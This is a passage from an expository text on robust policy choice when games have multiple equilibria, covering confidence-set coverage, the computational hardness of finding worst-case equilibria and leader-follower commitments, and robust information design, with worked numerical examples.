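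So far the policymaker has known the limits of her candidate set. If she estimates them from data, she needs an extra margin for sampling error. Suppose the data show only that q lies between two limits, which she estimates at 0.3 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.05. A's guarantee depends on the lower limit and B's on the upper one:

| Interval for q | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B |
|---|---|---|
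| **Estimates taken as exact: 0.30 to 0.80** | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| **Covers each value with 95% probability: 0.22 to 0.88** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| **Covers the whole set with 95% probability: 0.20 to 0.90** | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Allowing for sampling error changes her choice from A to B. The interval in the second row has at least a 95% chance of containing each possible value of q taken separately, while the interval in the third row has at least a 95% chance of containing all the possible values at once. Statisticians often prefer the kind in the second row because it is narrower.

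In *Set coverage and robust policy*, Henry and Onatski (2021) show that this preference is a mistake for a maxmin decision maker. In their example, half of a population is male and half is talented, and either all the men are talented or all the women are. A planner can offer education to men, to women or to everyone. Offering it to the talented sex yields B/2, where B is the benefit of educating a talented person. Offering it to the other sex yields −B, and offering it to everyone yields 0.

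If the planner considers both possibilities, she offers education to everyone. But a region that covers each possibility with 95% probability may leave out one of them up to 10% of the time. She then offers education to only one sex and believes that this guarantees B/2, when the true guarantee is −B. With a region that covers the whole set, there is at least a 95% probability that the true guarantee of her choice is no lower than the one she calculated. Henry and Onatski say that the argument applies equally to minimax regret.

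The policymaker needs the wider interval even though each policy depends on only one of its ends. She chooses between the policies after seeing the data, and an error at either end can make the wrong policy look safe.

Manski's more basic objection, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), is that Wald's theory gives no justification for ignoring states outside a confidence set, because observing data that are improbable in a state does not rule that state out. A rule based on such a set may be convenient to compute, but Manski would still judge it by its performance in every state the decision maker considered possible before seeing the data.

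## How hard the worst case is to compute

With two policies and two equilibria, the policymaker can work out her guarantees by hand. In larger games, a maxmin decision maker has to solve an inner problem, finding the worst equilibrium under a given option, and an outer problem, finding the option whose worst equilibrium is best. Either problem can be hard when the other is easy.

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also provide one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that any NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, but nobody has proved that none does.

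### Finding the worst equilibrium

If the players use only pure strategies and the decision maker has the whole game as a table, she can easily find the worst equilibrium. She checks each cell to see whether any player would gain by switching strategies, and among the cells where none would, she picks the one that is worst for her. This method doesn't work for mixed strategies, because there are infinitely many combinations to check.

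In *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved that several questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard, even with two players. One is whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player gets at least a given payoff. Another is whether a game has only one equilibrium, so a policymaker may not be able to find out quickly whether the game she faces has several. Their proof turns a network into a game that has an equilibrium with the required payoffs only if the network contains a group of k points that are all linked to one another. But the payoffs with and without such a group differ very little, so the proof did not settle whether a fast algorithm could come close to the right answer.

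Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, closed that gap with a different construction. They start from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables makes every clause of a logical formula true. In their game, each of two players can name a variable with a value (such as "x₁ is true"), a variable alone, a clause, or a separate strategy f. The payoffs work as follows:

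- Two players who name values that don't contradict each other get n − 1 each.
- A player who names a variable alone gets n if the other names a value for a different variable, and 0 if it is the same one. This beats n − 1 on average if the other player mentions that variable with probability below 1/n. In equilibrium, players who name values must therefore spread their choices evenly over all n variables.
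- A player who names a clause gets n if the other names a value that does not make the clause true, and 0 if it does. If the other player's values leave some clause false, naming that clause is therefore a profitable deviation.
- Playing f yields n − 1 against anything except f, so neither player will settle for less.

Each assignment that makes the formula true gives an equilibrium in which each player gets n − 1. In the only other equilibrium, both players play f and get ε each, where ε can be any positive number.

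Conitzer and Sandholm make ε tiny, so that a good equilibrium exists only if the formula can be true. Their proof works for any positive ε, so for the worst case we can make ε large. Suppose n = 10 and ε = 10,000. The worst equilibrium then has a total payoff of 18 if the formula can be true and 20,000 if it cannot. Even a rough estimate of the guarantee would show whether the formula can be true, so approximating the guarantee is NP-hard too.

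These results concern the hardest games of a given size, and Gilboa and Zemel point out that typical games might be easier. The results assume only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, that a standard form of satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. The NP-hardness results still hold, but there is now less reason to think the running time must grow exponentially.

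### Correlated equilibrium as a shortcut

A decision maker can avoid this difficulty by considering correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Gilboa and Zemel showed that most of the questions they studied become easy for correlated equilibria, because the equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. If the decision maker's payoff depends only on the outcome, her expected payoff is also linear in these probabilities, so she can find the worst correlated equilibrium by linear programming.

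The game of chicken shows what she gives up. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one driver swerves, the other does not, and the total payoff is 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, and the expected total is 28/3, or about 9.3. The worst Nash equilibrium therefore gives a total of 9.

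For correlated equilibria, let w be the probability that both swerve, x that only driver 1 does, y that only driver 2 does, and z that neither does. Driver 1 must be willing to obey both pieces of advice:

- Told to swerve: 6w + 2x ≥ 7w, or 2x ≥ w
- Told to go straight: 7y ≥ 6y + 2z, or y ≥ 2z

Driver 2's conditions are the same with x and y exchanged. The expected total payoff is 12w + 9x + 9y. Since x and y are each at least 2z and the four probabilities sum to 1, z is at most 1/5. The total is at least 9(1 − z), so it is at least 7.2. The mediator reaches this minimum with w = 0, x = y = 2/5 and z = 1/5. The drivers then crash with probability 1/5, compared with at most 1/9 in any Nash equilibrium.

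The figure of 7.2 is a safe lower bound because every Nash equilibrium, and every mixture of Nash equilibria, is also a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a planner who cares about the total payoff can replace the game with something worth 7 for certain. Using the bound, she keeps the game without having to look for Nash equilibria. If the replacement is worth 8, she accepts it, although the game would have guaranteed her 9 if the drivers play a Nash equilibrium. The bound is therefore reliable when it leads her to keep the game, but it may be too cautious when it leads her to replace it.

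Correlation also raises the best case. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) measures the gain by the ratio of the best correlated total to the best Nash total. In chicken the best correlated total is 10.5, and the ratio is 1.125.

With two players who have 100 strategies each, the linear programme has 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 obedience conditions, which standard software can handle. The number of players is a bigger obstacle. Thirty firms that each choose whether to enter have more than a billion possible outcomes, and the programme needs a probability for each. "Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the size of the full table, so it is little help when the table is too large to write down. Symmetry can make the programme much smaller. If the firms are identical and the planner cares only about how many enter, she can average any correlated equilibrium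 over all ways of relabelling the firms without changing her payoff. She then needs only 31 probabilities, one for each possible number of entrants.

### Choosing the option

If the decision maker has a short list of options, the outer problem is only a comparison of their guarantees. It becomes a real search when she can vary a price, a set of bonuses or a probability continuously. Chamberlain's concave programme and the algorithm for robust tests also search over many possibilities, but there the candidate sets do not depend on the decision maker's choice. A designer's choice x changes the set of equilibria E(x), and she faces what computer scientists call a pessimistic bilevel problem:

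sup over x of min over e in E(x) of u(x, e)

The formula has "sup" (supremum) instead of "max" because there may be no best option, only options whose guarantees come ever closer to a limit. This happens to the employer with two workers. If success is worth 12 to her, bonuses of 4.01 and 2.01 guarantee an expected profit of 5.98, and smaller amounts above 4 and 2 bring the guarantee as close to 6 as she likes. But with bonuses of exactly 4 and 2, the first worker is indifferent between working and shirking when the other shirks. Both shirking is then an equilibrium, and the guarantee falls to her expected profit there, (12 − 6)/4 = 1.5. If she can pay only in whole cents, the best contract has bonuses of 4.01 and 2.01.

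*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies a leader who commits to a mixed strategy. Several followers observe it and then play an equilibrium among themselves. In one example, the leader chooses the probability ρ of her second action. The followers have only one equilibrium when ρ < ½, and it gives her 5 + 5ρ. They have a second equilibrium when ρ ≥ ½, and it gives her 1. She can therefore guarantee any amount below 7.5, but not 7.5 itself.

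Planning for the best equilibrium can also go badly if the leader's choice is slightly off. In another of their examples, the leader gets 20 if she chooses ρ = ½ exactly and the followers play her favourite equilibrium. With any small error in ρ, that equilibrium disappears and she gets about 5.5, whereas she could guarantee herself 10 by planning for the worst.

Coniglio and colleagues also compare how hard the leader's problem is under optimism and pessimism:

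| Followers | Best equilibrium for the leader | Worst equilibrium for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | Easy | Easy |
| **Two, pure strategies** | Easy | NP-hard |
| **Three or more, pure strategies** | Easy | NP-hard even to approximate |
| **Two or more, mixed strategies** | NP-hard even to approximate | NP-hard even to approximate |

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the worst-case value to within a polynomial factor. Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017) reported this kind of hardness for followers who play any Nash equilibrium, in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*.

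In two of the rows, pessimism alone makes the problem hard. With pure strategies the inner problem is easy, because the leader can check the followers' table cell by cell for any commitment. For each cell, an optimistic leader can use a linear programme to find the commitment that makes it an equilibrium and gives her the highest payoff, and then keep the best result. A pessimistic leader must also ensure that no worse cell is an equilibrium, so she has to consider which sets of equilibria to allow, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

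The proof for two followers uses a well-known NP-hard problem, finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. The leader has one action for each point. The followers have one possible equilibrium for each point, which is an equilibrium only if the leader plays that point's action with at least some small probability. In that equilibrium, she gets 0 from the point's own action, 1 from the actions of points not linked to it, and a heavy loss from the actions of points linked to it. Her best plan is to spread her probability evenly over the largest unlinked group. If that group has J points, she guarantees 1 − 1/J, so anyone who could calculate her best guarantee would also know J.

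Correlated equilibrium helps less here than with the inner problem. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) reports that an optimistic leader's problem is easy when the followers can correlate, because she can choose her commitment and their behaviour together. A pessimistic leader chooses only her commitment, and the followers then behave in the worst way for her that it allows. Coniglio and colleagues therefore rely on an exact search that discards unpromising commitments. The search finds the supremum and, if no commitment reaches it, returns a commitment within a chosen amount of it.

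### Starting from the lowest actions

The inner problem is often much easier in games with strategic complements, where each player wants to do more when others do more. Wang's villages and the investment game of Morris and colleagues are examples. The method is to start with every player at its lowest action, let each choose its smallest best reply to the others, and repeat until no action changes.

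Suppose five shops could open on an empty street. The first opens whatever the others do, the second opens if at least one other does, and the third opens if at least two others do. The fourth and fifth each open only if all four others do. If every shop starts closed, the first opens in round one, the second in round two and the third in round three. The fourth and fifth stay closed because only three others are open. The smallest equilibrium therefore has three open shops. All five opening is also an equilibrium.

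The process cannot rise above an equilibrium, because if everyone's action is no higher than in some equilibrium, nobody's smallest best reply is higher than in that equilibrium either. As Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, at least one action rises in every round until the process stops. With d decisions and N levels for each, it therefore takes at most (N − 1)d rounds. If thirty firms each either enter or stay out, it takes at most 30 rounds, even though the game has more than a billion possible outcomes.

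A decision maker whose payoff rises with every player's action, like Wang's planner, needs to compute only the smallest equilibrium. If a decision maker's payoff falls with every action, her worst case is the largest equilibrium, which she finds by starting from the highest actions. If her payoff is lowest when some players act and others do not, her worst case may be neither the smallest nor the largest equilibrium.

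Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, review another result, by Milgrom and Roberts, that makes these guarantees more robust. The smallest equilibrium is also the lowest combination of actions that survives repeated removal of dominated strategies, which are those that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, so no mixed or correlated equilibrium puts any weight on lower actions. A planner whose payoff rises with every action therefore gets the same guarantee under all these solution concepts, and the shortcut through correlated equilibrium would not lower it. The earlier example of two firms choosing a technology was different because the total payoff falls when only one firm moves from the old technology to the new one.

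The method is slow when actions have very many levels. Etessami and colleagues proved that finding the smallest equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players who each choose a single number, if a short formula gives their best replies. In their proof, one player copies the other's number x. The other checks whether the binary digits of x, read as a list of true and false values, satisfy a logical formula. If they do, its best reply is x, and if they do not, it is x + 1. Starting from zero, the players climb one step at a time until they reach the first assignment that makes the formula true, or the top of the range if there is none. With 100 variables, this could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. (In Wang's model the actions are probabilities, which vary continuously. The process still approaches the smallest equilibrium, but there is no general limit on how many rounds it takes to get close.)

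Any equilibrium gives the decision maker an upper limit on her guarantee. When two players each choose one of N numbers, she can find an equilibrium in about log N steps by repeatedly halving the range. Dang, Qi and Ye (2020), in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, describe their method as the first polynomial-time algorithm, but its running time grows like (log N)ᵈ, where d is the number of decisions, so it is polynomial only if d is fixed.

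Two papers from late 2026 largely settle how much further this can be improved. In *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the exponent from d to roughly log d, but added a factor of 5ᵈ. They also proved that no algorithm that learns about the game only by asking for best replies at points it chooses can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps.

An algorithm that can examine the formula behind the best replies probably cannot run in polynomial time either. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that no such algorithm exists if any one of several assumptions about cryptography or a related search problem holds. So even in games with strategic complements, a decision maker may be unable to find a single pure equilibrium quickly when there are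 many players and finely divided actions. The result does not affect games like the thirty firms', where each decision has only a few levels.

### Disclosure by sorting

For some games with complements, the outer problem can also be solved quickly. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) considers a designer who knows the state of the world and chooses what to tell N agents, each of whom decides whether to act. She wants them to act and judges each policy by its smallest equilibrium. The paper builds on the sequential obedience condition of Morris and colleagues to formulate her problem as a linear programme. The unknowns are the probabilities, in each state, of inviting the agents to act in each possible order, including orders that leave some of them out.

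This programme covers any such game with two actions and complements, but its size grows extremely fast with the number of agents. There are 16 possible sequences for 3 agents and 9,864,101 for 10. With 10 agents and 100 states, the programme requires almost a billion probabilities.

Farhadi and Chli show that the designer can skip the programme under conditions much like those that made it best for Morris and colleagues' investors to act alike. She ranks the states by the potential when everyone acts divided by her benefit when everyone acts. As in that example, she then invites everyone in the best states until the average potential reaches zero, and may have to randomise in the last state. The amount of computation depends only on the number of states, so adding agents does not increase it.

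In one example, three people are deciding whether to get vaccinated. The state is favourable or unfavourable with equal probability. Full vaccination is worth 12 to the designer in the favourable state and 6 in the unfavourable state. If she invites people in random order and each expects only those invited earlier to accept, a person gains 0.65 on average from vaccination in the favourable state and loses 0.95 on average in the unfavourable one. The designer can therefore invite everyone in the favourable state and in a fraction 0.65/0.95, or about 68%, of unfavourable cases, which is worth 8.05 to her on average.

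If she reveals the state, she gets 6. The best public announcement guarantees up to 7.2. Always recommending vaccination would yield 9 in the best equilibrium but nothing in the worst. Another limit she can approach but not reach is 8.05, because under the policy that would give exactly that value, people are indifferent and might all refuse. Inviting everyone in 68% of unfavourable cases, slightly less often than under that policy, guarantees 8.04.

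A second simulation has 10 firms, 100 levels of readiness for a new technology, and an adoption cost of 2. The sorting rule recommends adoption to all firms when readiness is above 0.56, and in 24% of cases when it is exactly 0.56. A policy that relies on the best equilibrium recommends adoption whenever readiness is above 0.28, but no firm adopts in the worst equilibrium.

However, this simulation does not establish a guarantee for the sorting rule. The theory assumes that in at least one state a firm gains by adopting alone. Here a lone adopter's benefit is at most 2, which equals the cost. Refusing is therefore always a best reply when everyone else refuses, so "nobody adopts" remains an equilibrium whatever the designer discloses. If the cost were 1.99, a lone adopter would gain at the highest level of readiness, and the guarantee would apply.
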